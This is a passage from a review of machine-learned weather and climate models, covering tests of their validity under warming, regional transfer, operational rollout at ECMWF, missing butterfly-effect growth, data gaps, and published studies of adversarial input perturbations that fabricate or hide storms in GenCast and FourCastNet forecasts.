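The 2026 intercomparison, which barred CO2 as an input, ran the experiment on eight learned models from six groups. On the historical record, most had smaller average errors than the physics-based model GFDL-CM4, though GFDL-CM4 had not been fitted to ERA5. The learned models also reproduced the effects of El Niño. With the sea 4 K warmer, their results diverged much more than in any test on the historical record. The table lists their responses and two other properties. The two NeuralGCM variants have the same atmosphere and share a row.

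| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Sea temperature values used over land | Air temperature with a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | closer to ERA5 | merged with land values | land warms more than sea |
| DLESyM | closer to ERA5 | interpolated from the sea, also warmed | land warms more than sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | closer to ERA5 | fixed average, not warmed | general warming, no extra warming over land |
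| ACE2.1-ERA5 | less accurate | merged with land values | sea warms too little, land cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | less accurate | fixed constant, not warmed | sea warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 | less accurate | fixed average, not warmed | sea warms too little, land cools |

The third column shows a possible technical cause. Sea temperature has no value over land, so developers have to fill one in. In four of the models, that filler value stayed the same while the sea warmed, which produced a contrast at every coast that was absent from the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because land still warmed in ArchesWeather, which had a fixed filler, and cooled in ACE2.1, which had no fixed filler. Henn and colleagues suspect that the networks also differ in how they respond to a change that covers the whole globe.

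The 2023 warning still applies despite NeuralGCM's good result here. The newer version was trained differently, and the comparison covers only average air temperature and rain, so drift or a fault higher in the atmosphere could go unnoticed. The result also can't be checked against a true answer, only against what physics-based models agree on and the theory behind that agreement.

The three models whose land cooled also reproduced recent warming less well than the others. With so few models this may be chance, but it suggests that a poor recent trend is a warning sign. A model that reproduces the past well can still respond wrongly to warming, though. The ACE2 version trained on SHiELD reproduces the historical climate accurately, yet its land also cooled when Clark and colleagues warmed the sea by 4 K.

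### What a good fit to 1979–2020 leaves open

The sea surface has warmed by less than 1 K on average since 1979, so a 4 K test involves several times the warming in the record. Even within the record, a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers supply the observed sea temperature and the model computes only how the air responds. Projecting future climate also requires predicting how much the sea will warm. Developers also often choose among many trained versions by their fit to past climate, as Rucker and colleagues point out, so that fit is no longer an independent test.

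The range of conditions in the training data matters more than the length of the record. The ACE2-SOM emulator, trained at one, two and four times the recent CO2 concentration, accurately reproduced a climate at three times that concentration, which was not in its training data. It also did reasonably well in a 70-year run in which CO2 rose by 2% a year until it had quadrupled. It got an abrupt quadrupling wrong; that run combined high CO2 with a cool sea, a combination missing from its training data. Clark and colleagues also do not expect the emulator to work with the observed sea temperatures of past decades, because those are cooler than in any climate it was trained on.

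Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, called their emulator's responses to separate changes in sea temperature and CO2 "not entirely realistic". Mahesh and colleagues (2026), cited by Clark and colleagues, supplied the missing physics. At every step, they used a physics-based radiation scheme to calculate how the extra CO2 would heat or cool each layer of clear air, and added the result to ACE's prediction. They also changed the network so that the prediction for each place depended more on its surroundings than on distant regions. Rainfall and evaporation then responded to a sudden CO2 change as expected. But these runs held the sea temperature fixed, and the calculation leaves out the quick response of clouds.

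### Warming one patch of sea at a time

How much the sea will warm depends on the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere:

N = F + R

N is the net energy entering the Earth system, F is the change in N caused directly by CO2 and other factors, and R is the further change in N as the surface warms. In a stable climate R becomes more negative with warming, because a warmer Earth loses more energy to space. Satellites measure N but can't separate F from R.

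Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, estimated R with ACE2. They divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches and warmed or cooled one patch at a time by up to 2 K, with everything else fixed. Each run lasted 12 simulated years, for a total of 2,616 years, which was feasible only because the emulator is fast. The result is a map of how strongly a warmer sea in each place changes the Earth's energy balance.

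The map broadly resembled the average of five physics-based models, with weaker local effects. Warming the western Pacific also heats the upper air over the eastern Pacific. This makes the air there more stable, so more low cloud forms and reflects sunlight back to space. Warming the eastern Pacific breaks up the low cloud and lets more sunlight in. ACE2 reproduced both effects, although nothing in its training had isolated them.

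The researchers then multiplied the map by the observed sea temperature changes since 1870 and added up the results:

R ≈ sum over all places of (sensitivity × local temperature change × share of ocean area)

In ACE2, R did not fall as the world warmed, though it should have. A map that looks right can give the wrong total because the total is a small difference between large effects. Suppose warming in some regions sends 4 extra units of energy to space and warming in others retains 3, for a net loss of 1. If a model underestimates the 4 units as 3 but gets the other regions right, its net loss is zero.

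An older version, ACE-FV3, showed the reverse. Its map was noisy and had the wrong sign in places, but its total was similar to those of the physics-based models, perhaps because its errors cancelled out. Anyone who checked only the map or only the total would have misjudged one of the two emulators.

The negative result for ACE2 has some weaknesses. The total was more realistic when Van Loon and colleagues used only patches warmed by 4 K, and in the physics-based models, too, the total depends strongly on whether the patches are warmed or cooled. ERA5 also has the wrong trend in N, so a perfect copy of ERA5 would have it too. But ACE2 failed to reproduce ERA5's yearly values of N even within its training period. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that an emulator must conserve energy to make reliable predictions of this kind, and the ACE2 version they tested does not.

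### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

When a model fails a 4 K test, it is hard to tell whether the values were too extreme or the model had learned the wrong response. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, separated these causes by using the middle of the Holocene, when a different orbit changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons but the climate was not much warmer or colder overall. In a physics-based simulation of that time, at most 0.01% of ocean temperatures and salinities in any region were outside the range of the pre-industrial simulation, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with doubled CO2.

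Subel and Zanna trained an emulator of the full depth of the ocean on about 290 years of the pre-industrial simulation. From the heat, wind stress and sunlight at the surface, it predicted temperature and salinity a month ahead. They then tested it with surface conditions from the Holocene simulation. The emulator reproduced the large-scale pattern of change in the upper ocean and the changes in the seasons, but made these changes too small. Two simpler models, which calculated the ocean's state directly from the surface conditions with no memory of its earlier state, also reproduced much of the pattern near the surface. They missed the seasonal changes, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves.

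The emulator failed to reproduce the slow changes in the deep ocean. Training had covered chains of at most eight months, but deep water takes decades to centuries to adjust. Subel and Zanna had anticipated part of this problem, so they gave the slowly changing variables more weight in the training error. That reduced the emulator's average bias but had little effect on its response to the new climate. They also tested versions saved at different stages of training and found that a version could reproduce the average state of the pre-industrial ocean well without having learned how the ocean responds to a different climate.

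## How do models come to be used where they have not been shown to work?

A learned model accepts any input of the right size and returns numbers in the usual format, so nothing in the program stops anyone from using it outside its validity range. A developer tests the model for certain places and purposes, a company or weather service offers it to others, and a user acts on its predictions. Any of them can prevent misuse or start it. A buyer, for instance, may assume that the developer has already done the relevant test. The emulators of a warmer climate in the previous section are one example of misuse, but most known cases are closer to everyday use.

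### Three damage maps for Seattle

The most complete example in the 2022 catalogue concerns earthquakes. One Concern, a start-up with founders from Stanford and tens of millions of dollars in venture capital, sold software that used AI to show emergency services where people would need help after a disaster. Arizona, Pennsylvania and the World Bank signed contracts with it in the year to August 2019, according to The New York Times' *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response*.

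Seattle wanted the software to help it decide where to open shelters. McGovern and colleagues reproduce the damage maps from three successive versions, all for the same hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake, and the maps differ greatly. The versions used different data sources, and there were also programming errors, such as counting each apartment in a high-rise as a separate structure. That error shifts the predicted need for shelter towards districts with high-rises. City planners had nearly finished their shelter plans using the original version and had to revise them. Seattle considered ending the contract and kept the system only because the company found an outside funder and could offer it for free.

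T.J. McDonald of the city's emergency management office found another problem when he reviewed a simulated earthquake. A popular big-box store was greyed out on the map, which meant the software had not analysed it. Rescuers relying on the map might have sent no immediate help to the people inside.

Nobody could compare the maps with a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Seattle, but both of these flaws could be found without one. If three versions give very different maps for the same earthquake, at least two must be badly wrong. Anyone who knew the city could also look for a familiar building.

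One Concern claimed that it could estimate the damage on each block with 85% accuracy within 15 minutes of an earthquake. In *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response*, a critic named Logan calls such claims misleading and warns that they could divert help from people who need it. He said that the company had withdrawn a job offer after he raised concerns. A former head of an engineering team said that it fired him for objecting to a culture of dishonesty. Both men were in dispute with the company, so their accounts need some caution. Even without their accounts, the 85% figure is hard to interpret. If 85% of blocks had little damage, a map showing little damage everywhere would be 85% accurate but useless to rescuers.

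*A Tech Answer To Disaster Aid Is Falling Short* (The New York Times, 2019) reports that San Francisco ended its contract amid concerns that the predictions were unreliable. Holdeman, who writes about emergency management and had talked to the company's staff over several years, was more favourable in *Should We Fear What Technology Can Deliver?* (2019). He thought the product could work, although it was basically "untested" in a large disaster. He may have been right, but that is a reason to run a trial, not to base shelter plans on its predictions.

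### Moving a model to another region

The hemisphere problem mentioned in the catalogue comes from the Earth's rotation. Air circles a low-pressure system anticlockwise in the Northern Hemisphere and clockwise in the Southern. Meteorologists measure this turning as vorticity, which is positive for anticlockwise motion. Suppose that somebody fits a very simple parameterization to northern data and gets, in convenient units,

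rain = 2 × vorticity

A rule that predicts 2 mm of rain per unit of vorticity gives 6 mm for a northern low with a vorticity of 3, but −6 mm for an equally strong southern low, whose vorticity is −3. A forecaster would notice negative rain, but many programs reset it to zero, so the forecast shows an ordinary dry day during a storm. Reversing the sign of vorticity south of the equator would fix the rule, but the person moving the model has to know the problem exists.

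Global models learn from both hemispheres and should not make this mistake, but their skill varies by region. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison in which Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics-based HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes and on the eastern sides of ocean basins. They suggest that the training error may give more weight to points near the equator. This explanation is uncertain, because such weights are normally proportional to the area of the grid cells, so a square kilometre in Norway counts as much as one in Kenya.

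For Bangladesh, Hasan, Yildiz and Kamruzzaman (2026), in *Assessment of the GraphCast AI model for precipitation forecasting*, tested GraphCast's rain forecasts one to three days ahead. GraphCast had a lower typical error than the European and US physics-based models and the highest correlation with the observed rain. It did better in the centre and north, where the monsoon is more uniform, than on the coast and in the south-eastern hills. But for extreme rain it did worse than both physics-based models on two scores:

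critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

GraphCast's critical success index was between 0.448 and 0.517, and its false alarm ratio was between 0.481 and 0.552. If both scores come from the same counts, GraphCast caught nearly all the extreme rain in these cases, but about half of its warnings were false. At the better end of both ranges, 100 warnings contain about 52 hits and 48 false alarms, and an index of 0.517 implies less than one missed event. The scores at the worse end also imply less than one missed event per 100 warnings.

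This is the opposite of what happens in many other tests, where learned models predict extremes that are too weak. A forecaster in Dhaka who had read about those tests and raised the predicted rain to compensate would have made the forecast worse.

People can also use a model to estimate a quantity that it doesn't predict directly. During the humid heatwave of 2023 in South Asia, learned models underestimated the highest levels of heat danger over Bangladesh, according to a study by Pasche and colleagues that Messori and colleagues summarise. Dangerous heat depends on humidity as well as temperature, but none of the models predicted surface humidity, which had to be derived from other variables. Good temperature scores therefore could not have shown that the danger levels would be right.

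### Few stations to check against

A company can offer a global model in every country at little extra cost. McGovern and colleagues warn that it may lack local observations to validate the forecasts, and may not learn of the consequences unless it works with people there. They cite Google's flood forecasts for India and Bangladesh, which Google developed with local and government partners, as a better example.

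Malawi's weather service took part in such a partnership with the Norwegian weather service and ECMWF. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* reports that the partners had an ambitious timeline and built on existing tools, including Bris, the learned model that underestimated the winds of storm Poly. They launched the Malawian system in October 2025. The national service has since been evaluating it in daily operation, with more training planned for 2026 (ECMWF's *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*).

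Heavy rain in December 2025 was an early test of the system. According to slides from an ECMWF workshop, it seemed to spread the rain over too large an area, its wind speeds may have been too low, and it forecast temperature less well than people had first thought. These are possible problems to investigate rather than measured biases, because the comparison covers only one event. The slides also list better observations among the Malawian service's priorities, including instrument maintenance and data sharing.

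Malawi has few weather stations. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* that an international fund is spending 3.8 million dollars to restore four surface stations there and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years. With few stations, forecasts start from a poorer analysis and forecasters have fewer observations to check them against. ERA5 can't replace the missing observations because it is less reliable where observations are sparse, and a model trained on it may have copied its errors.

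Faults also take longer to find where there are few weather stations. Suppose a country has ten stations, and each records a dangerous downpour once in ten years. A one-year trial would then include one such downpour on average. That is too few to tell whether a system catches nine in ten downpours or only half, even though the trial would also include thousands of ordinary temperature readings.

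### How ECMWF introduced its learned models

ECMWF (2025) announced that it was launching AIFS Single alongside its physics-based system, and that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The learned model's grid was coarser, with a spacing of 28 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. The director of forecasts, Florian Pappenberger, called the two systems complementary and said that users decide what best suits their needs.

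Users can only decide well if they know a model's weaknesses, and ECMWF did not know all of them when it launched its model. It explained afterwards in its newsletter that it could now begin to understand, with feedback from forecasters, how the model performs in individual weather events. ECMWF had based the launch on average scores, and much of the testing on particular storms and cold spells came later. This was less risky because forecasters also had the physics-based forecast and could compare the two before issuing a warning.

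The feedback identified faults besides the weak tropical cyclones discussed earlier. Slides from an ECMWF workshop show a six-day cloud forecast for August 2025 that was too smooth and lacked overcast skies, and another with a blocky pattern. The learned ensemble also predicted snow where there should have been none. It developed errors in its pressure and temperature fields over warm high ground, but apparently only after day ten, so they should not matter to someone using a three-day forecast.

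ECMWF published such problems on a web page of known issues. When it released the ensemble in July 2025, it urged users to read that page before considering the data for operational use. WeatherBELL, a company that turns the data into products for its own customers, quoted this notice in *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More* (2025), but a later customer may see only a map. ECMWF also keeps a list of known issues for its physics-based model, so having such a list does not mean a model is unfit for use.

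Some faults led to changes in the program. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version whose last layer keeps rain from going below zero and makes the rain and cloud variables consistent with each other. These limits rule out impossible values, but they don't ensure that a dry forecast is correct, as the example from the Southern Hemisphere shows.

A model can also end up outside the conditions it was validated for because its input changes, even if people keep using it in the same way. ECMWF's learned ensemble starts from the analysis of the physics-based system, so an upgrade of that system changes the learned model's input. ECMWF scheduled new versions of both for the same day, 12 May 2026 (ECMWF), and published scores for the new learned ensemble started from the old and the new analyses (ECMWF). Comparing these scores tests the change of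 input directly, but they cover only January to March 2026, so they would not show a problem with summer thunderstorms over Europe.

### The blizzard of February 2026

In the United States, too, forecasters could still compare learned models with a physics-based one when a blizzard hit the north-east in February 2026. Simon (2026), in the radio commentary *AI and weather forecasts*, reports that the conventional US model, the Global Forecast System, predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while forecasts from AI models were less certain. Twenty inches (51 cm) fell in New York's Central Park, the ninth-largest snowfall on record for Manhattan. Simon calls the storm a grey swan, a foreseeable but unlikely event with severe consequences, and suggests that learned models may need built-in physics to predict such storms.

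The storm shows that a physics-based model can give the better early warning of a dangerous event, which is a good reason to keep one running, but it can't show which kind of model is usually better. A learned model that did better in 80% of such storms would still do worse in one out of five, and people are more likely to discuss the storm in which it failed. Messori and colleagues cite a study of high-impact winter storms on the US East Coast in which learned models had errors up to 20 to 30% lower than physics-based ones. They also cite Feldmann and colleagues, who studied thunderstorm conditions and warn that single cases easily lead to different conclusions from larger samples.

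A less certain forecast can also be right. If a model gives a 40% chance of heavy snow in ten similar situations and heavy snow falls in four of them, its probabilities were right, even though its forecasts for those four will look too uncertain. To judge the Global Forecast System's confidence, one would have to count the blizzards it predicted that never came. Simon gives no probabilities and does not name the learned models, so the models can't be compared further. The snowfall itself was probably not outside the range of the models' training data either, since Manhattan had already had eight larger ones.

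### What forecasters base their trust on

There is very little research on how forecasters decide whether to trust a learned model. The 2022 catalogue relies on one experiment, the Met Office ranking of radar forecasts, in which the forecasters already knew the outcome. Another test could hide the outcome, record each forecaster's decision on a warning before and after they see the learned forecast, and count how often the decision changed for better or worse. More trust is not always an improvement, because accepting a bad forecast can be as harmful as rejecting a good one.

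Experience may be a poor guide to how a model handles rare weather. A forecaster can check a temperature forecast every day but may see a severe windstorm only once in several years. Most of the experience that builds trust in a model therefore comes from ordinary weather, where learned models do best.

Many people get forecasts from a model without a forecaster to interpret them. McGovern and colleagues cite a survey in which weather apps had become the main source of weather information for younger people. An app presents every place in the same way, while a local meteorologist can point out that a particular valley floods or that tonight's forecast is unusually uncertain. App users then have to judge for themselves whether the forecast is valid, with less information than anyone else involved.

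### When the better forecast depends on the user

Even a well-tested forecast may suit one user and not another. Suppose that ten damaging windstorms occur in 100 days, and that each causes a loss of 100 unless people protect themselves, which prevents the whole loss. Forecast A catches nine of the storms but gives 15 false alarms. Forecast B catches six and gives two. For someone who acts on every warning,

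total cost = warnings × cost of protection + missed storms × 100

| Cost of protecting once | Forecast A | Forecast B | Never protecting | Protecting every day | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 220 | 440 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 40 | 1,060 | 720 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

Forecast A is better when protection means tying down a market stall, at a cost of 5, but B is better when it means closing a port, at a cost of 40. In the port's case, following A is worse than ignoring both forecasts. Following either forecast costs the same when protection costs 18.75.

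Price and colleagues tested GenCast for such users with a measure called relative economic value. It divides what a forecast saves by what a perfect forecast would save, both compared with the cheaper of always or never protecting. As the cost of protection rises from 5 to 40, A's value falls from 0.62 to −0.10 while B's rises from 0.13 to 0.47. A single accuracy score can't show that the better choice depends on this cost.

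A probability forecast could serve both users. If a storm has probability p, doing nothing costs p × 100 on average, so protection saves money on average when p is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. That threshold is 5% for the stallholder and 40% for the port. But this works only if the probabilities are reliable, and a deterministic model such as AIFS Single doesn't provide any probabilities.

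Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, found the same kind of reversal between ECMWF's two systems. In some Southern European cities, HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it caught more events. AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive, because it gave fewer false alarms. This agrees with Biegert and colleagues' findings on record-breaking weather. The preferred system also depended on the city and on whether the hazard was temperature or wind, so the finding doesn't provide a general rule for choosing between them.

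Olivetti and colleagues also allowed for losses that grow when a forecast misses several events in a row, and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. These assumptions often changed which system came out ahead. In the windstorm example, suppose that people follow only a share s of A's warnings, chosen at random, because so many turned out to be false. A then costs

24 × 5 × s + 100 × (10 − 9s) = 1,000 − 780s

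when protection costs 5. If people still follow all of B's warnings, A loses its advantage once they ignore more than about 28% of its own.

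## What happens when the inputs are noisy, incomplete or tampered with?

Every forecast starts from an imperfect description of the current weather, so a model's response to input errors matters even in its intended use. A model is too sensitive if a slight change to its input alters the forecast far more than the same change would alter the real weather. It is not sensitive enough if starting states that would lead to different weather produce nearly the same forecast. The forecast then looks more certain than it is. The same model can have both faults, each for different kinds of error.

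### Small errors that should grow

Theory and detailed simulations suggest that the smallest errors grow fastest. An error too small to affect a large weather system directly can, within hours, change where a thunderstorm forms, and the altered storm then changes the winds around it. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that it makes even the largest weather systems unpredictable after about two weeks, however good the observations are.

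Some invented numbers show where such a limit comes from. Suppose that an error in the largest weather systems takes 6 days to ruin a forecast, that an error in systems half as large takes 3 days to reach the largest ones, and that the time keeps halving with size. An error in the very smallest eddies then ruins the forecast within

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 days

Now suppose that the variance of an error doubles every day whatever its size. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller makes its variance a million times smaller, which adds about 20 days of useful forecasts because 2²⁰ is about a million. Another thousandfold reduction adds another 20 days, so there is no limit to how far ahead forecasts can be useful.

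Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested which pattern Pangu-Weather follows. They started five forecasts from slightly different versions of the analysis for 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America, and did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model. The differences were either as large as ECMWF's estimate of the uncertainty in its analysis or a thousand times smaller. The measure of spread was

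difference kinetic energy = variance of the west–east wind + variance of the south–north wind

at a height of about nine kilometres.

With the realistic differences, the two models broadly agreed. With the tiny ones, ICON's spread on a 2.5 km grid grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Pangu-Weather's spread only tripled in three days and ended roughly 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also diverged in much the same places for tiny and realistic differences (a correlation of 0.74), whereas ICON's diverged in mostly different places (0.21).

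A follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), added five learned or hybrid models. It also varied the size of the initial differences and estimated how far ahead each model could forecast if those differences became ever smaller.

| Model | Early growth of tiny differences | Implied limit of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | very fast | 12 to 13 days |
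| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | slow | none |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | slow | none |
| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | fast | about 17 days |
| GraphCast on graphics processors | fast | about 15 days |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors | fast | about 17 days |
| FourCastNet on graphics processors, GenCast | slightly raised | unclear |

The fast growth in some of the learned models was noise, not the butterfly effect. In ICON the early differences appeared where it rained, but in these models they were scattered across the map. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the noise disappeared when they ran on ordinary processors. It probably arose because the models calculate with fewer digits on graphics processors, which can produce rounding errors larger than the tiny differences under test. All these results come from a single starting date, although each forecast covers the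 whole globe and therefore many kinds of weather.

### Why learned models miss this growth

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The errors in ERA5 and the operational analyses are as large as the present uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, so a model can't learn from them what effect an error a thousand times smaller would have. Training on squared error also does little to make a network give different answers for two almost identical inputs.

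Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but for a different reason. They trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. This output contains no observation errors, and PlaSim itself shows the butterfly effect, but the networks still lacked it. They argue that this is because the data leave out small and fast processes and the changes between saved states.

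The test used a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather systems, and 256 fast ones. A network that learned from only the slow variables, saved at long intervals, had no butterfly effect (the rapid growth of tiny errors). One that learned from every variable at every time step did have it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All twelve networks in the test had the same design and were trained on squared error, so the averaging of possible futures can't be the main reason for the difference.

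Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison because its developers trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, intending the short steps only to fill in the hours between long ones. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour network continuously, tiny differences grew quickly, and the smallest grew fastest. But its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. The fast growth didn't always occur where it rained, and the network produced more fine-scale variation than ERA5 contains, so some of the growth may come from a fault in the network. The team doesn't claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather.

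If this explanation is right, learned models are accurate partly because they lack this sensitivity. They learn the average effect of small processes on large weather systems without the errors those processes would add. Making the models more realistic in this respect could make their forecasts worse.

### What this means for ensembles

Learned models need so little computing that forecasters can run thousands of forecasts from slightly different analyses. In the 2023 test, each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16 hours on one processor core, compared with 2,900 hours for ICON at a similar resolution. But a large ensemble is useful only if its forecasts diverge at the right rate.

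Three days into forecasts that started from realistic initial differences, Pangu-Weather's variance was 1.9 times lower than ICON's. If ICON was right, Pangu-Weather's standard deviation was only about 73% of what it should have been. For normally distributed errors, a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes would then contain about 77%. The shortfall arose on the first day, when Pangu-Weather smoothed away fine detail and some of the spread with it. Pangu-Weather's lack of a butterfly effect contributed little, because the effect becomes important only when initial uncertainty falls to about 10 to 20% of its present level.

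Selz and Craig therefore find no sign that the missing effect harms today's operational forecasts, with possible exceptions such as heavy thunderstorms over North America and tropical cyclones turning into mid-latitude storms. Learned ensembles such as GenCast also get much of their spread from the random numbers they use for each member. The test kept these numbers fixed, so it doesn't measure the spread of GenCast's normal forecasts.

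The fault would matter more to a weather service deciding whether to pay for better observations. In Pangu-Weather, each halving of the initial error would add the same amount of lead time, while in ICON the gains shrink and eventually stop.

### Starting from a different analysis

Centres use different physics-based models and methods to produce their analyses, so two analyses of the same moment can differ systematically. A learned model may then treat a difference between data sets as a difference in the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned to predict

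forecast = old average + 0.6 × (analysis − old average)

and that an upgrade makes every analysis 0.5 °C cooler. The forecast falls by only 0.3 °C, so it is 0.2 °C too warm by the standard of the new analysis. At longer lead times the factor drops below 0.6 and the bias approaches the full 0.5 °C.

Starting a model from a different analysis than the one it was trained on can make little difference. Pangu-Weather was trained only on ERA5, but Selz and Craig started it from ECMWF's operational analysis and found only minor differences when they used ERA5 instead. This was a side check covering one date and three days of forecasts, so it doesn't show that a model would perform well with an analysis from another centre, or with biases that appear only in certain regions or seasons.

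Comparisons between models can't easily settle the question. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn against attributing WeatherNext 2's advantage to its design alone, because it started from a different analysis than the other learned ensembles and had trained on more recent years. The choice of reference data also reversed some rankings for record-breaking heat. A cleaner test would start one model from both analyses and score it against weather station measurements. ECMWF's comparison for its May 2026 upgrade did start one model from two analyses, but only for a short period.

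### Observations lost in the storm

Most learned models never receive an input with a hole in it, because data assimilation fills the gaps. For a single reading, the blending works like this:

analysis = short forecast + K × (reading − short forecast)

K = variance of forecast error / (variance of forecast error + variance of reading error)

Suppose the short forecast gives a wind of 20 metres per second with a typical error of 4, and a station measures 30 with a typical error of 2. The weight on the measurement, K, is then 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and the analysis is 20 + 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 28 metres per second. If the station has lost power, there is no measurement and the analysis stays at 20. The learned model receives a number in both cases, with nothing to show that the second is only a forecast.

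Storms cause such gaps where readings are most valuable. McGovern and colleagues call this the weather acting as its own adversary. They show a photograph of a weather station near El Reno, Oklahoma, destroyed after it recorded a gust of 151 miles per hour (243 km/h) on 24 May 2011. A hurricane, however, can cut the power to many stations before the wind peaks.

The gaps also distort the training data. Suppose five storms have peak gusts of 30, 35, 40, 55 and 60 metres per second, and the stations fail at 40 in the two strongest. The average recorded peak is 37 metres per second instead of 44, and the three strongest storms look the same. A model trained on these readings would learn that gusts stop at 40, and a test against the same readings would appear to confirm this. Marking the last two values as "at least 40" would show that their true peaks are unknown.

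A model that forecasts directly from observations, like ECMWF's prototype, is more vulnerable to missing data because it has no separate analysis to fill in the missing values. Its developers could prepare it by hiding inputs at random during training, as Yermakov and colleagues did with a climate emulator. But storms don't knock out stations at random, and a failed satellite removes data for a whole strip of the globe at once. A realistic test would withhold data from the stations closest to the strongest winds and, in a separate run, all the data from one satellite. It would then compare the model's loss of accuracy with that of a physics-based system without the same data.

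### False reports from the public

People can also corrupt the data on purpose. The app mPING collects weather reports from the public, and somebody once used it to file false wind reports for Alabama. McGovern and colleagues reproduce a screenshot in which the reports trace the state's border. Anyone who saw the map would recognise the prank, but a program that checks each report separately might accept them all. A few false reports placed near a real thunderstorm would be much harder to detect.

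People have a stronger motive to file false weather reports for money than as a prank. McGovern and colleagues cite estimates that about 10% of weather-related insurance claims are fraudulent, and some of these may end up in databases of severe weather. If 10 of 100 hail reports are false, the count of hail events is 11% too high. A fraudulent claim is more believable on a day when hail fell nearby, so the false reports would tend to look like plausible weather.

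Like the biased hail and wind reports discussed earlier, these false reports cause harm mainly when they are used to train and test models. Tampering with the analysis fed into a trained model, by contrast, changes one forecast but not the model.

### Why chosen changes have more effect than noise

A model can be nearly unaffected by random noise and still respond strongly to small changes that somebody has chosen. For small changes δ to n input values, the forecast at one place changes by roughly

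w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where each w is the forecast's sensitivity to one value. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n. If every change pushes the forecast in the same direction, the total grows with n itself. With five million inputs of equal weight, the chosen changes have about 2,200 times the effect of random ones of the same size. A test with random noise can therefore reveal very little about how a model responds to manipulation.

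### Fabricated and hidden storms in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) looked for changes of this kind to GenCast's input data. For each of 100 large towns and cities, they picked a random date in 2022, altered the ERA5 data for two days earlier, and tried to make the model predict extreme wind, heat or rain there on that date. They used a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid and took the median of five forecasts. The table shows averages over the 100 places.

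| Forecast | Increase in noise needed for an extreme | Change in the forecast when noise rises by 0.25% | Attacks detected at the level needed for an extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.1% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 3.0% |
| Rain in 12 hours | less than 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.2% |

In the experiments, the attack's changes could affect the whole globe, and the percentages give the resulting increase in the total noise of the analysis. The abstract instead describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. Independent errors add up by their squares, so raising the noise by 0.08% takes changes about 4% as large as the existing noise, since √(1 + 0.04²) ≈ 1.0008. If the existing noise in temperature were 1 °C, the changes would typically be 0.04 °C.

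Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events by changing the inputs two and a half days before each event's peak. GenCast no longer forecast heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan (2020) in the target region, and instead showed the storm weakening plausibly over the sea. Hurricane Katrina's predicted track moved away from New Orleans. The altered forecast for the 2006 European heatwave showed temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, low enough that a forecaster would probably have questioned them.

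The detection test checked whether the total variance of the analysis was higher than normal. It assumed that the normal variance is constant and exactly known, which gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, but it still missed at least about 97% of the attacks. Two older attack methods needed larger changes, and the test caught over 95% of their attacks, except for one method's temperature attacks, of which it caught 46%.

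However, the low detection rates are only for a test of total variance, and local or physical checks might still catch the attack. The limit on the changes applies to their spread over the whole grid, so they could be larger in some places. If all of them fell on 1% of the grid points, they would be ten times larger there, or 0.4 °C in the example above. The test also didn't check whether the altered winds and pressures still balanced, or whether the altered values agreed with nearby stations.

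### Targeted changes in FourCastNet

In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet using ERA5 data from 2018. They altered the starting conditions to make the forecast for the next day resemble the weather expected four days after that. When they did not restrict the changes, the temperature forecast came closer to this false target than to the real weather. Changing only the temperature near the ground had a similar effect.

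In a third version, Arif and colleagues changed only the temperature over part of South America. The forecast changed there and stayed the same elsewhere, but the new temperatures did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes in information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change.

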